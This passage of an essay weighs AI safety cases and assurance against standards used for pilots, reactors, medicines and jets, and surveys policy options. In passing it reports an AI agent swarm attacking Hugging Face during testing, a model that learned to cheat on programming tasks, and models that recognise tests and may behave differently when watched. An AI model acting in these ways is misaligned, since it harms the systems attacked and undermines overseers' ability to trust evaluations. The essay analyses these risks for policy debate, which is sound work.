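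Probabilities expressed in words can be multiplied only if each is given a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10 per cent. If Anthropic's "very unlikely" meant 10 per cent, and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work failed 40 per cent of the time, the combined probability would be 4 per cent, or 400,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Anthropic may well mean something far smaller, but its wording doesn't specify a number. Some of its claims are also about "expected harm", which combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, so they can't be compared directly with a limit on probability.

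The evidence could support numbers for some of the factors. To reach Russell's limit of one in 100 million with three equal, independent factors, each would have to be about one in 460. By the rule of three, about 1,400 staged attacks without a failure would show that the safeguards meet this figure, at least against attacks of the same kind. The probability that this model is misaligned is harder to estimate, because it is one model, not a series of trials. A developer would need a record of about 1,400 comparable models, none of them misaligned.

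Outsiders have criticised the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another part of Anthropic's February report, where the company rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research as very low. The reviewers found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August misalignment rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

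In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the reviewers' verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. This is awkward for a safety case, whose purpose is to supply the reasoning. If reviewers accept the rating for reasons of their own, the document has informed their opinion without providing the assurance. Mowshowitz still wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic disclosed. The disclosures included mistakes the company could have kept to itself.

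### OpenAI's case for continuing to train

A safety case written only after a model is finished can come too late, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

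OpenAI's proposed guidelines would have developers avoid rewarding models that cheat, track whether models recognise tests, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and run live monitoring that can pause training, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The veto guards against one manager's optimism but is less useful against an assumption that everyone in the company shares, which was the problem with the Nimrod.

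By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. None of the measures reported in September is an upper limit on the probability of a disaster, though some could help establish one. If a monitor caught all 300 staged escapes, its miss rate for escapes of that kind would probably be below 1 per cent. But existing models would have staged those escapes, and the safety case has to cover the model still in training.

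### Putting numbers on the branches

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which assigns a probability to each branch of a fault tree and carries the uncertainty through to the final figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems. Assessors estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A critic can then dispute one branch without rejecting the whole assessment. Most branches still have no failure records, so the numbers have to come from expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists.

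The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 for biological risk, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4 per cent with safeguards on both the models and DNA orders. These estimates have the form a safety case needs, with one number for capability and another for safeguards. But the remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, although the increase covers all models rather than one.

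Experts also disagree widely. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The groups were still that far apart after months of exchanging arguments. Spread evenly over the period, the estimates are about 39,000 and 5,000 times Russell's limit, so AI would fail to meet the limit by either estimate.

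### Two objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues accept arguments made in words and doubt that many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere will work for frontier AI. They object that AI developers start building the safety case too late. When aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe, they point to decisions throughout its design that made failure less likely, as well as to test results. AI developers tend to examine a finished model, find no unacceptable behaviour and base their case on that. A fuller case would also explain what they left out of the training data, why they chose one training method over another, and how they will respond to problems after release. OpenAI's proposal, published six months later, moves in this direction by starting the case during training.

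They also point out that the usual way of scoring risk, which combines probability with severity, fails if extinction counts as infinitely bad. Any chance of it, however small, is then an infinite risk, and no model could pass. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In Britain, however, this principle applies below a ceiling. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances, whatever it would cost to reduce. If AI developers adopted the principle without the ceiling, they could justify a very dangerous model by showing that the cost of making it safer would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

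Bloomfield and Rushby make the more basic objection that work to make AI more reliable, though welcome, isn't assurance unless it justifies a bound on how often the system will fail. They doubt that anyone understands neural networks well enough to justify one, so a developer following their advice would give little or no weight to the claim that the model doesn't seek to do harm, and would base the safety case on guards. Feakins and colleagues want better records of how a company trained its model, but those records would not by themselves justify such a bound.

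### Is a case in words enough?

Supporters of qualitative cases can point out that aviation regulators accept software on evidence about how it was developed, without a measured failure rate. A written case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants, and gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. METR's criticism of the February report would have been much harder to write if Anthropic had only announced that its models were safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often have no fixed standard of correct behaviour to measure against, so they argue by comparison, for example that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces.

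The aviation precedent is weaker than it looks. An aircraft's software is one box in a fault tree that also includes components with measured failure rates. There is a failure limit for the whole system and a list of what happens if the software fails. In a frontier model's safety case, nearly every box contains a verbal judgment instead of a measured rate. Comparing a model's risk with an existing level of risk has a similar limitation. It can work for an assistant that evaluates tenders, because people already do that job and make mistakes at some rate, but there is no existing rate of losing control of superhuman systems to compare against.

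A qualitative case can therefore meet Russell's demand that developers justify their systems before using them, but not his demand that they show the risk is below a stated number. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence, because he thinks writing safety cases harms their reasoning. Developers could reduce both problems by giving a probability range for each word such as "unlikely" and recording how their claims turn out. If "unlikely" meant 10 per cent, about one in ten of the things a company called unlikely should turn out to be true, and after a few dozen such claims outsiders could tell whether to trust its judgement. This record would cover only claims that somebody can later check, and a claim that a model will not end human civilisation can never be confirmed, only proved false.

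## Whether people, medicines and institutions meet the same standard

Pilots, surgeons and heads of government don't have safety cases either. Nobody can interpret a surgeon's neurons or prove that a reactor operator will stay calm in an emergency, and some governments control enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. Society trusts people in these roles on the basis of exams, interviews, elections and a record of good behaviour. If that is enough to trust a human brain, requiring proof of safety or a full explanation for a neural network looks like a double standard.

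People accept thin evidence of each other's safety. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying to qualify. By the rule of three, 1,500 hours without a crash show only that the pilot crashes less than once in 500 hours. An airline flying 1,000 hours a day at that rate would lose two aircraft a day. Interviews and medical checks can also miss a dangerous person. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden a mental illness from his employer deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

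### Reasons and causes

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known academic version of the objection. It concerns software that helps decide who gets a loan, bail or parole. A judge can give reasons for a decision, but the reasons may not be what caused it. The paper cites research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors alike, however hard they tried to be impartial. It also describes an experiment in which people asked if they could jump the queue for a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" worked better than giving no reason, although it explains nothing.

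Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the same sort of reasons from a machine as from a person, such as which factors counted and what would have changed the outcome. A driver might learn from an insurer's program that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. Insisting on seeing a program's inner workings sets a standard no judge has ever had to meet, and may keep deep learning out of the fields that would gain most from it.

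This is a good argument about what the driver is owed, but the explanation doesn't show how often the program is wrong, which is what Russell wants to know. Reasons of this kind aren't enough after an accident either. The 737 MAX software pushed the nose down because its input indicated that the nose was too high. That explanation is correct, but to prevent the next crash, engineers also had to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

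The paper also gives little support to anyone who wants lenient rules for powerful AI. It says the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what is deciding. It calls for certification and regular checks of actual performance for high-stakes decisions, and for more transparency from a leader who can send an army to war than from an ordinary official. By that rule, an AI system or a government that could kill millions of people faces a very demanding standard.

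### Why people trust people

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people, but argues that what matters is whether the hidden processes behind their decisions are "stable, uniform, and safe". Human processes evolved slowly, in similar environments, and everyone has long experience of them. AI systems change quickly and are built with different data and goals. In Hill's extreme example, no human would choose to turn the universe into paper clips, but an AI might do so as a strange way of following its instructions, and give plausible reasons for each step. If a new kind of human were as varied and unfamiliar as AI, Hill says, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

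This explains why 1,500 hours can be enough for a pilot. Most of the evidence about a new pilot comes from earlier pilots, who had the same kind of body, similar training and the same wish to survive. An airline therefore starts with a much stronger prior belief about a new pilot than an AI developer has about a new model.

"Safe" is the weakest of Hill's three words. Russell told NDTV that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo believed it had a religious duty to kill all human beings and lacked only the expertise to do it. Humanity has survived so far partly because one person or small group can do so little.

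People are uniform in the sense that they have similar needs and fears, so experience with one person helps us predict how another will behave. But they don't all make the same mistake at the same moment, the way copies of a single model can.

### What reactor engineers assume about operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that people may be the main source of risk in some safety-critical work, and its analysts include the probability of human error in their fault trees. One method they use, from *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman and colleagues, 2005), starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing the problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out the response. The second figure comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, 2011). Most events in the reactor models need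 both steps, so the usual starting point is about 1.1 per cent. Analysts then adjust it for eight factors, including stress, training and the time available. If the operator has barely enough time for the diagnosis, the probability of the diagnosis failing rises tenfold.

Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling once a year, the automatic system fails once in 1,000 times, and an operator then has to notice and start a pump. If the operator fails 1.1 per cent of the time, both fail about once in 91,000 years, well within the American goal for core damage of one in 10,000 a year. If the operator has to act quickly, the operator's failure rate rises to about 10 per cent and both fail once in 9,900 years, which just misses the goal. The designers can then add a second automatic pump, or a bigger water tank that gives the operator more time. The plant can tolerate an operator who fails once in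 90 attempts because it rarely depends on the operator alone.

These figures are rough. For a later method, intended partly to reduce differences between analysts, the NRC had a structured panel estimate the probabilities. Analysts also don't treat a crew's mistakes as independent. Under SPAR-H, even a weak link between two actions raises the chance of a second error after a first from one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

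Still, nobody had to understand how the brain works to estimate these human error rates. Another NRC method divides a human action into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams, and uses these parts to calculate the chance that the action fails. An opaque component can therefore have a useful failure rate. A neural network with an equally narrow job, such as finding a runway, could have one too, but a general-purpose model has no list of tasks for which to calculate failure rates.

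### A thousand operators and a thousand copies

Spare capacity works well against errors that come one at a time. If 1,000 operators each make one decision per round and err independently once in 1,000 decisions, they average one error per round. If they are replaced by 1,000 copies of a model that has the same error rate but always err together, all 1,000 will err at once in an average of one round in 1,000.

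| Per round | Independent operators | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no error | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 err | 1 in $10^{3000}$ | 1 in 1,000 |

An organisation that can handle up to nine errors at once, and runs one round a minute, would face more than it can handle about once every 18 years with the operators and about once every 17 hours with the copies. Copies also work faster, and at one round a second they would make their shared error every 17 minutes on average.

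Real cases fall between the two columns. Operators who learned from the same faulty manual share some errors. If one error in 20 has a cause that affects all of them, the chance that ten or more of them will err rises to about one in 20,000. Copies of a model don't always fail together either, because they receive different inputs. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, many of the agents never joined the attack.

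The harm one person can do is limited because they act in only one place at a time. The co-pilot who crashed the Germanwings flight controlled one aircraft, and his colleagues landed theirs safely that day. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, and a hospital can suspend her after a few unexplained deaths. However, engineers can test a model in the same simulated emergency a million times and then repair every copy overnight, which isn't possible with surgeons.

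Penalties can also deter people, who have something to lose. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to counter bad motives, and that machines have none. This was easier to believe in 2019 than it is now, because training can reward the wrong behaviour, as it did for the model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. A better reply is that the organisation can remain responsible. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends keeping the human standard of explanation for official decisions, partly because the public agency then remains fully responsible however it reached the decision. This works when a court can order the agency to pay a benefit it wrongly refused, but not when the harm is so great that no court survives.

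### Medicines

Medicines are one of Russell's own examples of good regulation, but regulators don't require anyone to know how a drug works. Doctors have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still disagree about its mechanism. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the new drug or a comparison, which may be a placebo or an older treatment. The groups should then be alike on average in everything except the treatment, so a large enough difference in their health is evidence of the drug's effect, even if its mechanism is unknown.

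Drug trials can establish only moderate limits on harm. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a trial of that size has a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. When a million people take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure, and the regulator may withdraw the drug. Approval was still reasonable if the drug saved many more lives, because the patients who run the risk are also the ones who may benefit.

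A fault in a drug's molecule is in every tablet, just as a fault in a model is in every copy. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957, caused malformations in about 10,000 babies before manufacturers withdrew it. But a molecule is the same in the pharmacy as in the trial, whereas a language model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

So the comparison supports Russell's view that the developer should have to produce the evidence, but counts against his view that the evidence must be a proof or an understanding of the system. It doesn't suggest a way to demonstrate a limit of one in 100 million.

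### Jet engines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, draws the opposite lesson from aviation to Russell's. In remarks reported by TechSpot, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He said in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* that airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". The magazine's editors added that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

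He is right that nobody proved jets safe before flying them. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked, and traced the crashes to metal fatigue. Later designs were stronger because there were still people alive to investigate the crashes, and they had a cabin they could test and knew enough about metal to understand the result.

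LeCun assumes that engineers can learn from mistakes with AI as they did with jets. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". If he is right, repeated engineering is a sensible plan. But that is the point in dispute, and the history of jets can't settle it, because no air crash could have wiped out humanity.

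Engineers sometimes build things that have to work the first time. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes colleagues who made an instrument for a probe that would fly through the sun's outer atmosphere. Because they couldn't test it there, they modelled how each part would behave, then heated, shook and irradiated the equipment and compared the measurements with the model's predictions. The instrument worked. The essay argues that advanced AI needs the same approach, because developers would get no second attempt with the first system able to seize power irreversibly, but that nobody yet knows how to apply it.

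One reader of the essay is more hopeful, suggesting that if 99.9 per cent of the AIs in a data centre behave well, developers can build a reliable institution out of imperfect members, as societies do with people. That could work for the independent operators in the table above, but not for identical copies.

LeCun also criticizes today's models. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he called current generative AI "not very controllable". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that language models produce nonsense on the long tail of questions that their training didn't cover. He told TIME that he would build future systems with fixed objectives, so that "by construction" they could not produce output that breaks their guardrails. This proposal is closer to Russell's "make safe AI" than the jet comparison suggests, and LeCun would also have to show that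 the construction works.

### When there is no human to compare with

Being as safe as the human it replaces is a sensible minimum for a driverless car. Human drivers have a known crash rate, and the car does the same job on the same roads. Waymo's record shows that a company can meet that standard for injuries without explaining its networks. If regulators kept the car off the roads until somebody could explain every parameter, more people would be hurt. The double-standard objection succeeds in cases like this, and it refutes any general rule that a system must be understood or proved safe before people rely on it.

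Loss of control over a superhuman system has no such human baseline. The nearest comparison is with governments that hold nuclear weapons. They have gone 81 years without a nuclear war, which by the rule of three shows only that the chance is below about 3.7 per cent a year. That upper limit is 3.7 million times Russell's limit for extinction, although a nuclear war might leave survivors. Governments have never been shown to meet anything like his standard, and people live with the danger because they haven't found a way to remove it. A new AI system would add its own risk to this danger, and our inability to inspect a president's reasoning is no evidence of how large that added risk would be.

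## The cost of requiring AI that can be assured

Requiring developers to show that an AI system is safe before using it would have drawbacks for society, and opponents say they are too great. Their competitiveness objection is that methods that allow assurance perform far worse than deep learning, that a company or country that adopts them alone falls behind, and that delay postpones whatever good AI would have done.

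### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for the first part is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing power produces better results. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, Sutton expects search and learning, which can make use of more of it, to work best in the long run.

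This is a strong argument against hand-written knowledge but a weaker one against assurance. Deep Blue's search was a conventional program that its makers understood. Proof checking also benefits from more computing power, because a model can try a million invalid proofs and lose only time. Systems that combine conventional programs with deep learning can also succeed. In *Written Testimony*, Russell describes AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, as a traditional program that explores a tree of moves, with deep networks choosing the branches and evaluating the positions.

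Recent developments support the objectors more. In 2023 Russell told the Senate that language models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, couldn't deliberate for long because they had a fixed number of layers, and still got multi-digit addition wrong. He thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce general-purpose AI. Developers have since got round the limit on deliberation by training models to write out their reasoning. Each word becomes part of the next input, so a model that writes 10,000 words goes through its layers at least 10,000 times before it answers. Agents can also keep notes in files, which gives them a kind of memory.

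METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By its estimates, this length rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, had risen from about 5 per cent to 97.6 per cent in 14 months, although the problem set was corrected in between.

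Russell's specific doubts are therefore out of date. He may still have been right that scale alone wasn't enough, since the gains also came from new training methods and tools, and he warned the senators against complacency. The progress doesn't undermine his argument about assurance, because a model can become more capable without anyone learning how to limit its failure rate. But acting on that argument now would mean giving up more, whereas anyone who expected deep learning to stall would have thought they'd lose little by abandoning it.

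### What a proof costs

The standard example of how much work proof takes is seL4, the verified operating-system core that withstood attack in the DARPA helicopter tests. Its developers reported in 2009 that it had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that the C code met its specification took about 20 person-years, nine of them spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C.

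At a rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a similar proof for the Linux kernel, which has roughly 40 million lines, would take about 50,000 person-years. It would probably take more, since the effort tends to grow faster than the length of the program.

AI is reducing this cost. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested whether language models could write programs from thousands of formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose software fills in much of the proof automatically, but on only 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier task of completing the proof for an existing Dafny program, the best success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In 2026, OpenAI reported formalising its Navier–Stokes argument in 17 hours. The benchmark programs are much smaller than an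 operating system, whose parts interact, so these results don't show how much cheaper another seL4 would be. If AI reduced the work a thousandfold, verifying Linux would take about 50 person-years, which a large company could easily afford.

The same saving wouldn't produce a proof that a chatbot is safe, because nobody has specified what the proof would have to show. The first part of the objection is therefore getting weaker for conventional software and for narrow tasks with a checkable answer, but it remains strong for general conversation, where no assurable system performs nearly as well as a language model.

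### The giant birds

Russell answers that the industry chose this problem. In the fable from his 2024 talk, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 soon loses out to the breeding of larger and larger birds. Once the birds reach a wingspan of 150 to 200 feet, they can carry passengers, and they attract nearly all the investment. The breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration to certify them. The agency replies that in all the tests the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back when they can prove the birds are safe. The breeders then lobby Congress, which abolishes the rules.

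Russell mocks the companies' warning that a rule requiring high-confidence statements about safety would let China take over the world. He replies that this is "not the human race's problem", since the companies chose the technology. This works as an argument about who should bear the burden of proof, because a regulator has no duty to license a product that the company itself has made impossible to check.

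The fable misleads about the alternative to deep learning. Its audience knows that aeroplanes work, and that in reality they beat birds without a regulator's help, but nobody has yet built a well-founded system that can do what a language model does. The history of certification also counts against the fable. The US government began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, after two decades of flying, and the Wright brothers' machine could not have met a modern standard. The fable's birds also fail every test, whereas today's models pass most of theirs, and the dispute is about whether passing is enough.

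### A speed limit or a barrier

A company that accepts Russell's argument still has rivals. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can either wait for assurance or release its system immediately. If they make the same choice, they share the market equally, but if only one releases immediately, it takes 80. The chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 5 per cent if one releases immediately and 10 per cent if both do. The table shows the first company's average payoff.

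| First company | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50 | 19 |
| Releases at once | 76 | 45 |

Each company gets 26 more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does, so both release at once and get 45 each. If both waited, they would get 50 each. A fine above 26 would make waiting the better choice, but if the regulator caught only half the violations, the fine would have to exceed 52. The table leaves out the harm the disaster would do to everyone else.

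Gilman reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports that Russell believes every head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone.

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then reaching agreement with authoritarian governments. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment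 from them, but he now thought an extra year or two would be well spent.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei, and President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

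Russell replied by proposing a barrier across the track, and he told NDTV that Amodei was in effect asking for one too. That reading is generous, because although Amodei wanted evaluators to confirm that companies had taken adequate time to make their models safe, he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Pacing gives developers more time, but a barrier would also stop them if they used that time and still couldn't show that the system was safe.

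His follow-up in November contained both. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a plan under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. If a generation took 60 days to build, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations a year from about six to between two and three. When the wait ends, a company can use the model regardless of what anyone has learned about it, unless an agency extends the wait. The plan also includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, which are a barrier if somebody can measure them. Two researchers quoted in the article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, say that nobody can reliably do so, and that a company might carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

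Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. If only American companies observed a 90-day wait, the waits for two generations of models could use up a six-month lead. A requirement that took years to satisfy, as full assurance might, would delay them by far more than any lead they now have.

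Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. This makes it easier for America to slow down alone, but it also gives China a reason to distrust the offer of a joint slowdown. Russell is more hopeful about cooperation and cites the ban on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. That agreement was easier to reach because chemical companies could make substitutes that did the same job, and no such substitute exists yet for general-purpose AI.

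### What a year's delay is worth

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Delay also harms people, even if nobody can tell in advance who they will be.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, which is a guess, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 per cent should therefore accept the delay if it removes even a hundredth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent should oppose the delay even if it removes the risk completely.

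This calculation poses a problem for Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. An AI system with a one in a million yearly chance of causing extinction would exceed the limit a hundredfold, yet it would cause an expected 8,000 deaths a year against six million lives saved. Russell can answer that extinction also prevents all future lives, and that nobody asked the world's population to accept the risk. He also disputes that the benefits require the dangerous systems, and said in the 2024 talk that tightly constrained AI, such as a formal oracle, could provide safer cars and better medicine. If so, a strict rule for general-purpose systems would prevent only some of the benefits, though nobody knows how many.

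Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process. A reform that safely cut two of those years would more than make up for a one-year delay in the AI that discovers drugs.

### Reactors that nobody built

Nuclear power, Russell's usual model, shows both results of strict rules. In 1979, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, but the containment held, and most studies found no measurable effect on nearby residents' health. Reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity.

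The industry also almost stopped building reactors. Utilities cancelled more than 100 orders, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The two reactors it then approved, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, and Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. At that rate, burning coal instead of building a large reactor caused about 200 deaths a year.

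Safety rules were only one cause of the slowdown in reactor construction. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and builders managed some projects badly. Accidents also stop construction, so lax rules can leave a country without nuclear power too. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, and Germany shut eight within months of the Fukushima disaster in 2011. According to Gilman, the head of one AI company told Russell that governments won't act until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he considers this the best case.

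The comparison with nuclear reactors also understates how much Russell's rule would restrict AI. Reactor builders had designs that could satisfy the regulator at a price, but developers of large language models have no such design. The rule would therefore work as a ban until somebody invented one.

### Narrower rules

Several policies would cost less than a general requirement for assurance. One would regulate only the most dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that models trained with more than a set amount of computing be independently tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. The rule would leave runway cameras and most other AI alone, but it would cover every frontier model because the last two risks come from general ability. Governments can already act quickly.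 Gilman recounts that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

It is hard to decide what counts as a pass. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests and risk reports but worries that a company could satisfy the wording of the law without making anything safer.

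Staged release costs even less, because the developer earns money at each stage, but it does little to protect against a system that is dangerous inside the company before the first release.

Public money could pay for the alternative that the bird fable assumes exists. Russell wants a research institute of global scale and companies that build provably safe AI on a scale comparable to today's developers. Current spending on such work is far smaller. Analysts quoted by Bove expected American companies to invest more than $600 billion in AI in 2026, or about $70 million an hour. The whole budget of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is £59 million, equal to little more than an hour of that investment.

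These policies, and two stricter ones, need very different amounts of cooperation. One of the stricter policies is to use chips that cannot run unproven software, which Russell favours because nobody can stop software from spreading. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the other, a ban on superintelligent AI.

| Policy | What it assumes about coordination |
|---|---|
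| Limits on a few dangerous capabilities | One government can bind every company in its market, and foreign rivals stay behind or adopt similar rules |
| Waiting periods between generations | The same, plus inspectors who can see what companies do internally |
| Staged release | A company can start alone, but rivals may skip the stages |
| Public funding for alternatives | None at first, since one country can pay and others can use the results |
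| Chips that run only proven software | The few makers of advanced chips, and their governments, all take part |
| A ban on superintelligent AI | Every country able to build it agrees and accepts inspection |

Even companies that want to cooperate may need a law first, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. That makes a bill more likely to pass, but Trump could still veto it. Public funding for assurable AI needs neither an agreement between rivals nor a treaty, and it is the only policy in the table that would directly test whether such AI, the aeroplane in Russell's analogy, can be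 made to work.
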